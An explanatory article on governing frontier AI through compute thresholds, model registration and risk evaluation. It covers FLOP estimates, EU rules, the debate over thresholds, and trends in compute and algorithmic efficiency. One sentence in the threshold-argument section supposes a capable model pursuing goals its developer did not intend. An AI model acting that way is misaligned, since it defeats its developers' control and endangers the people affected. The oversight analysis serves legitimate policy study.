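# Compute thresholds, model registration and risk evaluation in AI governance

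## What the three instruments are and how they work together

Compute thresholds, model registration and risk evaluation are three instruments for governing the most capable AI models. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. A model registry is an official record of AI models and the companies that build them. A risk evaluation assesses the harm a model could cause, how likely that harm is and how well the developer has guarded against it.

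The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, names the three instruments together in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. The report describes Track II dialogues, in which experts from different countries meet without representing their governments. According to ITU, the participants have been working out "best practices for AI governance, including compute thresholds, model registration, and risk evaluation". Specialists from institutions in the global North and South took part and shared their approaches.

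An instrument counts as best practice if it achieves its purpose, with an acceptable burden, in more than one country. A compute threshold must identify the models that deserve scrutiny without including many harmless ones. A registry must give a government information it would otherwise lack, and a risk evaluation must find a danger while there is still time to act on it. The burden falls partly on developers, who do the paperwork and testing, and partly on governments, which need staff able to interpret the results.

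### Training compute

A computer trains a model by processing a large body of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations the computer performs during this process. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

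FLOP, a total count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of hardware. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that rate, it performs about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week at full speed. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used both units, setting one reporting threshold for models in total operations and another for computing clusters in operations per second.

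For language models there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 x N x D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, the model produces its prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and how to change it, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

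Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the inputs. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 x (405 x 10^9) x (15.6 x 10^12) ≈ 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which puts the model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below the revoked US order's threshold of 10^26.

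Kaplan and colleagues left out a term that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, because it is small for large models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, includes such details for Llama 3.1 405B and gets 4.06 x 10^25, which differs from the simpler estimate by about 6%. A developer can also start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed in FLOP per second and the share of that peak they actually achieved. According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods usually agree and differ by a factor of two at most. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept a margin of error of 30%. These differences don't matter for a model at nearly four times the threshold, but they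 could determine whether a model estimated at 9 x 10^24 falls above or below it.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, N is the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token counts as a 50-billion-parameter model. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula in this form as the standard approximation.

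Deciding which compute to count is harder. Developers first train a model on a huge, general body of text (pre-training), then refine it with smaller, more specialised rounds of training (post-training). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that post-training adds little to the total, usually around 1%, and that developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model generate 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute spent on testing the finished model or on failed experiments doesn't count, even if the experiments taught the engineers something. The gap between the two definitions was small when Heim and Koessler wrote, but it has grown. Erben and colleagues cite an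 estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

### Registration, notification and licensing

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a registry with an entry for each frontier model, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An entry would identify the developer and state whether the model is open-source, how many parameters it has and how much compute went into it. It would also describe the training data, the general architecture, the hardware, the security around the model, the results of the developer's own tests, the model's intended uses and how the developer monitors it after release. Developers would file an entry before deployment, then confirm or correct it twice a year. To limit the work, they could group related models into families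 and update the details only for the most capable members.

Notification is a narrower duty, in which the developer tells an authority about a model and carries on. The European Union requires this of developers whose models cross its threshold. In the notice itself, the Commission asks only for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer estimated it. From that alone, an official learns how large the model is but almost nothing about what it might do. An authority could build a registry from such notices only if it asked for more information and kept it up to date.

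Under licensing, the developer may not train or release the model until an authority approves. This distinguishes licensing from notification and registration, which let the developer go ahead if the authority does nothing.

McKernon and colleagues propose a registry without licensing, consisting mainly of information that developers already have. But their enforcement plan would bring registration closer to licensing. Besides fining developers who fail to register, they would require other businesses to check that any frontier model they use is on the register, which would make an unregistered model hard to sell. If officials could also reject an entry as incomplete, or delay it for months, the registry would work much like a licensing system. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, separates registration from authorisation. Companies register every substance they make or import above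 one tonne a year, and need special authorisation only for substances of high concern.

### Risk evaluation and capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers might give the model programs with hidden security flaws and count how many flaws it finds. The result is one of several inputs that a risk evaluation needs.

Two models that find the same number of flaws pose different risks if one company lets anybody download its model and the other offers access through a service that blocks suspicious requests. Heim and Koessler name further factors unrelated to the model's own properties: how many people want to do harm and have the means, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack or an accident. The same model may therefore be riskier in one country than in another, or less risky next year than this year.

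Rules can attach consequences to these assessments at different points. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which the developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as a maximum yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people. Risk thresholds are closer to what the public cares about, but Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates much harder to obtain than compute figures. A red line is a capability or behaviour that its proponents consider unacceptable regardless of safeguards.

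The distinction between capability and risk matters in European law. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, the law's term for risks of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The Commission accepts evidence that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but not the argument that safeguards will make a capable model harmless. Safeguards count later, when the developer assesses and reduces the risk.

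### One model from plan to release

Heim and Koessler see the compute threshold as an initial filter that identifies models for closer examination. That examination then determines which safeguards the models need.

In the timeline that Erben and colleagues sketch, the company reserves chips between three months and a year before training. At that point it has a rough idea of the model's size and knows the most compute it could use. One to three months before training, it settles on an architecture with 500 billion parameters, all of them active, and 20 trillion tokens of data. The formula gives 6 x 10^25 FLOP. On 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% of it, training will take about 87 days. Any company would do this calculation before committing that much hardware for three months.

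The planned training run exceeds the European threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross it. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins. Erben and colleagues propose that the company give notice when it makes its final commitment of chips, which they estimate happens between a few days and four weeks before the run starts. At this stage, the authority can learn the planned compute, the hardware, the schedule and the company's own forecasts, but it cannot test anything because there is no model yet. If the plan had come to 8 x 10^24 FLOP, the company would not have had to give notice yet, but the Commission would expect it to keep counting compute in case later training took the total over the threshold.

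Next the company registers. It can give its name and the model's size, data and hardware straight away, but it has no test results yet. McKernon and colleagues set the registration deadline at deployment, so a company could wait and file everything at once. Erben and colleagues prefer staged reports, with one when the company allocates the compute, a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final. Staged reports seem more useful to a regulator, who may need weeks to find testers and set up equipment.

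Full evaluation can start once the training run ends. Heim and Koessler want testers to refine the model and equip it as well as they can before judging it, because such enhancements can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would. Suppose the tests show that the model is poor at planning laboratory work but finds software flaws about as well as a specialist. It has then crossed a capability threshold for hacking, and the company must ask who will have access, whether its filters withstand determined users and how fast software makers could fix the flaws the model finds.

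None of the three instruments determines who then decides whether to release the model. Where the law requires only notification and registration, the company decides, and the authority can act on what it has learned only through any other powers it has. Under licensing, the authority decides. Two governments could therefore adopt the same threshold, registry form and tests but still differ on who decides, which is what matters most to a developer.

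The order of the steps follows from what the company can know at each stage. It can estimate compute before training by multiplying, because it chooses the number of parameters and tokens and pays for the chips. Capability results from training and can be only partly forecast. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as compute grows. By their figures, ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by about 11%. A developer can use this relationship to predict a model's loss before training it. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a regulator wants to know about particular abilities. Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts average scores across many tasks to some extent but does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

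The filter has to use training compute, even though it is a cruder measure of risk than evaluation, because evaluation results arrive too late to determine which models need scrutiny. A dangerous model trained with compute below the threshold therefore never enters the registration and evaluation process, unless the authority has some other way to bring it in.

### Developed and developing countries

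The ITU's "global north and south" corresponds roughly to developed and developing countries. In its statistics, the United Nations' trade and development body classes Europe, North America, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea as developed, and Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the rest of Asia and Oceania as developing.

China is in the developing group on this list and counts itself a member. The label is misleading for the governance of frontier models, because Chinese companies build them. China's government can set a threshold, open a registry and order tests, and domestic developers will have to comply. Ya-Qin Zhang, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has said China is working with industry on rules for testing, model registration and release, according to a conference report by eTrade for all.

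Most developing countries have no company that trains models near 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold in their law would at first apply to no domestic developer. They could reach foreign developers as the European Union does, by applying the rules to any model on their market, wherever its developer is based. It is doubtful that a small market has enough leverage for this, since developers may choose not to offer their models there. These countries' interests in the three instruments therefore differ from China's. Yet a meeting of Chinese and American scientists can count as North and South sharing approaches even if nobody attends from a country that only uses frontier models.

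## The arguments for and against compute thresholds

The debate over compute thresholds is about whether training compute is a good enough measure for choosing which models a government examines first, and whether any other measure would work better. Almost nobody in the debate believes that training compute measures danger well.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their argument for compute thresholds on six properties of training compute. The most important, and the most disputed, is that compute correlates with risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring stronger capabilities, and a more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it or it pursues goals its developer did not intend. People also use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures matter more. Each of these relationships is imprecise. Larger models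 have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities appear suddenly. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

The other five properties are practical. Compute is easy to calculate and known before training. A compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute to stay under it gets a weaker model if its methods stay the same. Deliberately lowering a benchmark score weakens a model much less. Outsiders can check compute, since a company that rents out chips knows how long they ran without seeing the customer's code or data. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a final training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and those for 10^26 about $70 million, at a rental price they considered optimistic.

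They conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter and should not determine by itself which safeguards a model needs. The cruder the measure, they argue, the less the duties attached to it should cost and the easier they should be to reverse. Crossing a compute threshold can oblige a company to notify an authority, test its model and assess the risks. It can even require precautions, such as guarding the model against theft, if the company may drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. Many rules, such as those on copyright or on discrimination in hiring, should ignore compute. Other regulators filter in the same way. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk, it first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the danger thoroughly only if it does.

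*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and colleagues, 2025) adds a legal argument. A law has to specify whom it covers, and a number is clearer to developers and judges than a phrase such as "advanced systems". The paper also suggests that compute could matter where no statute mentions it. A court could treat heavy use of compute as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm, and an agency could consider it in a national-security assessment or when weighing the costs and benefits of a new rule. These uses put more weight on compute than using it as a filter does, because a court decides liability, and it would presumably want to see test results as well.

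Large developers were early supporters of compute thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues cite 2023 proposals in which OpenAI's leaders suggested a threshold based on capability or compute, and Microsoft thought a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today".

### Whether compute tracks capability and risk

Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer that sells language models to businesses, led the early criticism. It set out its objections in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on a longer essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab. Cohere has an interest in the outcome because rules for developers could apply to it, and some of its evidence concerns its own products.

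Its main argument is that developers can improve a model in many ways without much more training compute, such as removing duplicates from the data, training a small model on the answers of a better one, or connecting the model to search and other tools. Cohere observes that on a public leaderboard, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Falcon with 180 billion, and Cohere's own Aya 23 with 8 billion beat BLOOM with 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they appear, because they use parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the amount of training text.

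Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024), an essay in a newsletter on AI policy, replies that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Both observations can be true, because compute may be a poor guide to which of two given models is better and still identify the leading group at a given time, which is all a first filter has to do.

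Cohere also stresses that capability and risk are different. It compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, regardless of whether the current feeds a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Even a small model trained on hateful text can produce hateful text. Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this. Transformer's essay says that thresholds are for dangers that models don't yet pose but soon may, such as real help with a biological weapon, and that racial bias and faked sexual images need other rules.

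There is also no evidence that harm becomes likely at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP in particular, whereas thresholds for low birth weight, or for the distance between aircraft and obstacles near airports, rest on evidence of that kind. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, makes the same criticism. The defence is that the number is meant to mark the limit of experience, not the start of danger. Transformer's essay proposes setting the threshold above the current generation of models and below the next, testing every model that crosses it, and raising it if the tests find nothing dangerous. This is reasonable if somebody does raise the threshold. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the European threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026.

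Reasoning models have done more to weaken the case for thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Such a model does better the longer it thinks, so part of its ability comes from inference compute, the computation used to run a model after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan's best counterexample is the smaller o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Heim and Koessler had written that summer that any weakening of the link between training compute and risk would probably be gradual, and that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling.

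Sympathetic researchers soon made the criticism too. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the shift could undermine frontier AI laws while governments were still writing them. GovAI, the research institute where Heim and Koessler wrote their paper, also concluded in its *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* (2025) that the assumptions behind the thresholds might be breaking down. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* (2025) gives a reason: an operation used for reasoning training probably adds more capability than one used for pre-training, so two models with the same total compute can differ widely in ability.

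Counting post-training compute, as the European Commission does, fixes part of this problem. Transformer's essay suggests counting inference as well, which seems much harder because a developer can't know before release how long customers will run the model on a task, or whether they will run hundreds of copies together. *Beyond Training* found no threshold regime that imposes a duty tied to inference. It still supports keeping the training threshold as "a useful pre-screen", but asks for separate rules on what happens after training. This is probably the strongest defence of compute thresholds still available in 2026, though it concedes that the training threshold can't govern models by itself.

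### Counting and checking

Even if compute is a good proxy, a threshold based on it is useless if nobody can agree on how to count it. Cohere asks how to count compute for models assembled from separately trained parts, and for models that several parties have fine-tuned in turn. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether lost operations count when a training run crashes and engineers restart it from an earlier point. They also ask whether, if a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, the threshold covers the model that the company then builds with less compute.

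The Commission's guidelines now settle some of these questions. Compute is harder to count for a model that keeps learning from its users after release, because it has no final training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that US states will count compute differently, so that an identically worded threshold covers a model in one state but not in another. These objections show that the rules need constant updating. They matter most for models near the threshold, where a different counting rule can change whether a model is covered.

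Checking the total from outside is a bigger problem in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures from developers. None has an independent technical way to confirm those figures or to find undisclosed training runs.

Regulators could track customers' compute use through records that cloud companies already keep. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which a provider calculates each customer's total from the chips the customer rented and reports it twice a year to the US export-control agency. A customer that rents 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days and runs them at 40% of their peak speed uses about 10^25 FLOP. The audit would show this total without revealing anything about the model, but it wouldn't show whether the customer trained one model at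 the European threshold or ten models at a tenth of it. It also wouldn't cover a developer such as Google, which trains in its own data centres, because no outside provider could report its use.

A working group of experts that advised California's governor on frontier models nearly reversed Heim and Koessler's ranking on this point. In June 2025, the group reasoned that outsiders can repeat a capability test, whereas checking compute may require someone to monitor the developer's computers. It also noted that few companies complied with an earlier New York AI rule that let them decide whether it applied to them. Heim and Koessler are right that compute could be checked without exposing trade secrets, but for now a threshold depends on developers' honesty. According to Transformer's essay, it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lying to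 the government about it. This argument is plausible for a few large companies but less so once a threshold covers smaller ones.

### Cheaper compute and a moving frontier

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, objects to the incentive that a threshold creates. US law regulates banks more strictly as they grow, but banks still want to grow. Companies already want to reduce their compute costs, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Cohere also expects developers to game thresholds. For example, the revoked US order had a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a developer could have avoided it by limiting the share of biological data.

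Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms are ordinary progress, not evasion. This makes little difference to the regulator, since a capable model falls below the threshold either way. A better reply is that the extra incentive to save compute depends on what the rules require above the threshold. A company is unlikely to redesign a $7 million training run to avoid a two-page notice, but it might do so to avoid months of testing. The largest models have also kept using more compute despite gains in efficiency. Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in 2024. David Sacks, until recently an AI adviser to President Trump, now associates leading models with about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

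Because developers have become more efficient and have also used more compute, regulators face a problem whether they raise the threshold or leave it where it is, as Ball described early on. A threshold that rises with the frontier covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, and smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities unobserved. But if regulators leave the threshold unchanged, it gradually covers much of the industry. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a 10^25 run that cost $7 million in mid-2024 would cost a little over $3 million at the end of 2026, which many start-ups could raise.

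A bill that Anthropic drafted for the US Congress treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks says some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicts that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. Whether the threshold is too low depends on its purpose. It should rise if it is meant to single out the newest and least understood models. But if the aim is to catch models above a fixed level of danger, efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, because a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one trained with the same amount in 2024.

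Lowering a compute threshold far enough to catch every dangerous model isn't practical. *Small models, big threats* (2026) reports that current limits leave people enough compute to run several kinds of harmful campaign with small models. It also finds that the compute these campaigns need overlaps heavily with what ordinary work needs, such as spam filtering, transcribing calls and predicting protein structures, so a threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would seriously disrupt that work.

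Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model. With the frontier at 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would now be 10^26. This would answer Sacks's objection, but it would exclude models that have fallen behind the frontier and are still dangerous.

### What a wrong classification costs

A compute threshold produces both false positives (harmless models above it) and false negatives (dangerous models below it). How much these errors matter depends on how the law treats models above the threshold.

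Let p be the probability that a model above the line is dangerous, B the harm that the duty averts if it is, and C the cost of imposing the duty on a harmless model. The duty is worth imposing if:

p x B > (1 - p) x C

Suppose a dangerous model would cause $500 million in damage, the amount above which SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted a harm as critical. If a registration form costs the developer $50,000 in staff time and gives officials a one in a hundred chance of preventing that damage, its expected benefit is $5 million when the model is dangerous. The form is then worthwhile if about one in a hundred models above the threshold is dangerous. A ban would prevent the full $500 million in damage, but if a harmless model is worth $250 million to its users, the ban is worthwhile only if more than one in three is dangerous. These figures are invented,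 but they show why a crude proxy like training compute can justify a form but not a ban, since it gives no grounds for estimating that one in three models above the threshold is dangerous.

False negatives also become more serious as the duty becomes heavier. Under a reporting rule, officials who miss a model lose an early warning, but they may still hear of it from testers or users, and European law lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A ban gives developers a strong reason to build the models it misses, because a company that may not exceed 10^25 FLOP will assign its best engineers to making a model trained with 9 x 10^24 FLOP as capable as possible.

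Some proposals use compute in this stricter way. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares plans for international agreements on AI, four of which would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, would have been illegal under two of the four. The spread suggests that compute alone is a poor guide to where danger begins. The two plans with the 10^27 limit also require licensing or monitoring from 10^25, which fits Heim and Koessler's advice that stricter duties should have higher thresholds.

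*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a compromise in which only developers that accept oversight could train models above a compute threshold. The threshold would rise over time so that it affected few systems, and access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. The developer of a harmless model could still train it, but would be delayed and might lose its lead over competitors.

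Critics' positions also depend on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Ball wants to drop compute thresholds as triggers for regulating models, but he would still accept reporting requirements at frontier levels of compute. He therefore disagrees with Heim and Koessler mainly over testing and risk assessment, which burden developers more than reporting does but much less than a ban would.

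### Alternatives and combinations

Heim and Koessler ranked other possible measures on the same properties. The ratings below are their own first judgements from 2024.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Known before training | Outsiders can check | Tracks cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
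| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |

The table rates compute "high" for how hard it is to evade, which looks generous after o1-mini. It also rates compute "high" for outside checks, but these currently depend on developers' own figures, so the rating describes what is possible rather than what happens now. Even so, compute is the only measure in the table that is both easy to obtain and available before training.

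Capability thresholds are closer to what regulators care about, but they are a poor way to decide which models a law covers. A government would have to order evaluations of every new model to find out which ones qualify, and Transformer's essay argues that this would ruin start-ups for little gain. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if a law applies only once a developer has found a dangerous capability, developers have a reason not to look for one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute as a proxy that went wrong, and defines frontier AI relative to other models, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. That definition keeps up with progress without being revised, but, as with capability thresholds, a developer can't be sure before training whether it will apply.

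User numbers are most helpful against accidents, which spread as more people use a model. They are a poor guide to the risk from a model stolen before release, and a developer that publishes its model for download may not know how many people run it. Revenue has a similar limitation, since a company can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything.

The final version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP only if the compute cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million at the time, so the cost condition was harder to meet than the compute condition. As prices fall each year, $100 million buys more compute, so a spending test automatically raises the compute threshold. The higher threshold protects small developers and leaves more capable models uncovered.

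Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They count between five and ten frontier companies in the United States, and expect this group to change more slowly than its models do. Because the rules would cover everything the company builds, nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as new, and the o1-mini problem wouldn't arise. The rules could also address risks that don't come from any one model, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

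Companies could try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with that tactic. Defining which spending counts is a bigger problem. The sample wording covers work whose "express or foreseeable aim" is a model with reasoning comparable to human cognition, and accountants may find that harder to apply than a count of operations. The larger weakness is that a company spending less than $1 billion could produce a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate if such models become common, and that they have no very good answer.

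California's working group was also wary of judging companies by their general size. It noted that small firms can build influential models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that a measure such as headcount would cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. This argument is weaker against a test based on AI spending than against one based on total revenue or staff. The group concluded that governments should not rely on a compute threshold alone, and that if they use one, it may work best as a cheap first screen. It found thresholds based on risk evaluations and on a model's actual impact promising but not yet practical. It advised lawmakers to choose the measure that fits the purpose of the rule, and to let regulators replace the measure as well as change the number.

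This position is close to Heim and Koessler's starting point, although the group reached it with less enthusiasm. Researchers more broadly have not agreed on it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which calls for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS to help settle such questions, identifies one camp that supports well-designed compute thresholds, one that opposes them, and one that would accept them only in combination with measures closer to risk.

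Legislators have begun to propose such combinations. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill from December 2026 that would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The spending test would exempt the start-ups that Sacks is concerned about. The bill would limit the share of its compute that a covered company may devote to frontier research and development, which is a much heavier burden than paperwork. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it because it could slow AI development. Given that aim, covering a developer whose model is harmless wouldn't count as a false positive.

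## Measurements of how well training compute predicts capability

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the size of the model, the amount of training text or the training compute. In the version that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, the loss L falls as a small power of the compute C:

L ∝ C^(-0.05)

By this formula, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But the formula doesn't predict when a model will acquire a given dangerous skill. If one token in 100,000 of the test text concerns the handling of pathogens, and the model's error on those tokens falls by half, the average loss drops by about 0.0005%, which is too little to notice. When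 OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

### How fast compute grows, and how many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the training compute of AI models from public information. Its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year. At fivefold annual growth, a threshold set at the frontier's level of compute would be a tenth of that level after 17 months.

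The same summary lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP. If the trend has held, the largest runs of December 2026 are near 5 x 10^27 FLOP, or 500 times the European threshold. Few leading developers publish the figures needed to confirm this extrapolation.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It labels nine of those estimates high-precision, fourteen low-precision and ten speculative. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 x 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 x 10^26, have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI could not determine whether another 22 models were above or below 10^25. Five of the 33 come from countries that the United Nations classes as developing, four from China and one from the Saudi oil company Aramco.

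The list ends with models from mid-2025, so the number today must be higher. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that during 2024 developers announced about two models a month trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. At that pace the total would now be nearly 70, and the pace has probably risen.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Epoch projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of training, then estimated how many models would exceed each threshold by assuming that other models would trail the largest one roughly as they have since 2010. The conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, gives 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030, while the aggressive one gives 80 and 528. These counts leave out models too obscure for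 Epoch's list of notable models. They also treat all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more.

In the forecast's median scenario, about 11 notable models released in 2030 would meet Heim and Koessler's moving threshold, a tenth of the compute of the largest model. In the other two scenarios, the number would be between 3 and 56. An authority could examine 11 models a year closely, but it would struggle with the hundreds that a fixed threshold of 10^26 would cover by then.

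### How fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

Better training methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If the saving is a factor of g each year, a capability that took C FLOP takes this much after t years:

C / g^t

If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to train takes about 3.7 x 10^23 FLOP three years later. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a review from October 2026, gives the most recent published rate, 3.22 times a year, which lowers the requirement to 3.0 x 10^23 FLOP. The 90% interval for that rate is 1.54 to 6.75 times a year, so the requirement after three years could be between 3.3 x 10^22 and 2.7 x 10^24 FLOP.

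That rate is based on what companies charge to run open-weight models (models whose parameters anybody can download) that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers subtracted the part of the price fall explained by cheaper hardware and attributed the rest to better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the same method and estimates a factor of about three per year. Prices reflect the cost of running a model, not of training it, so this is indirect evidence about training. But the review also reports a direct estimate for training, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to train a model to a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold reduction per year. Neither data set includes 2026, so neither would show any recent speed-up.

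Other methods give much higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability score and looked for later models that reached the same score with less compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because it had few data points. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only models that reached some capability level with less compute than any earlier model. Its median is a factor of 16 a year, and its preferred average, which rests on subjective weights, is 60.

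| Method | Gain per year | Compute needed three years later for what took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7x | 5.1 x 10^23 |
| Prices of open-weight models | 3.22x | 3.0 x 10^23 |
| Same capability score, median | 10x | 1.0 x 10^22 |
| Cheapest model at each capability level, median | 16x | 2.4 x 10^21 |
| Cheapest model at each capability level, weighted average | 60x | 4.6 x 10^19 |

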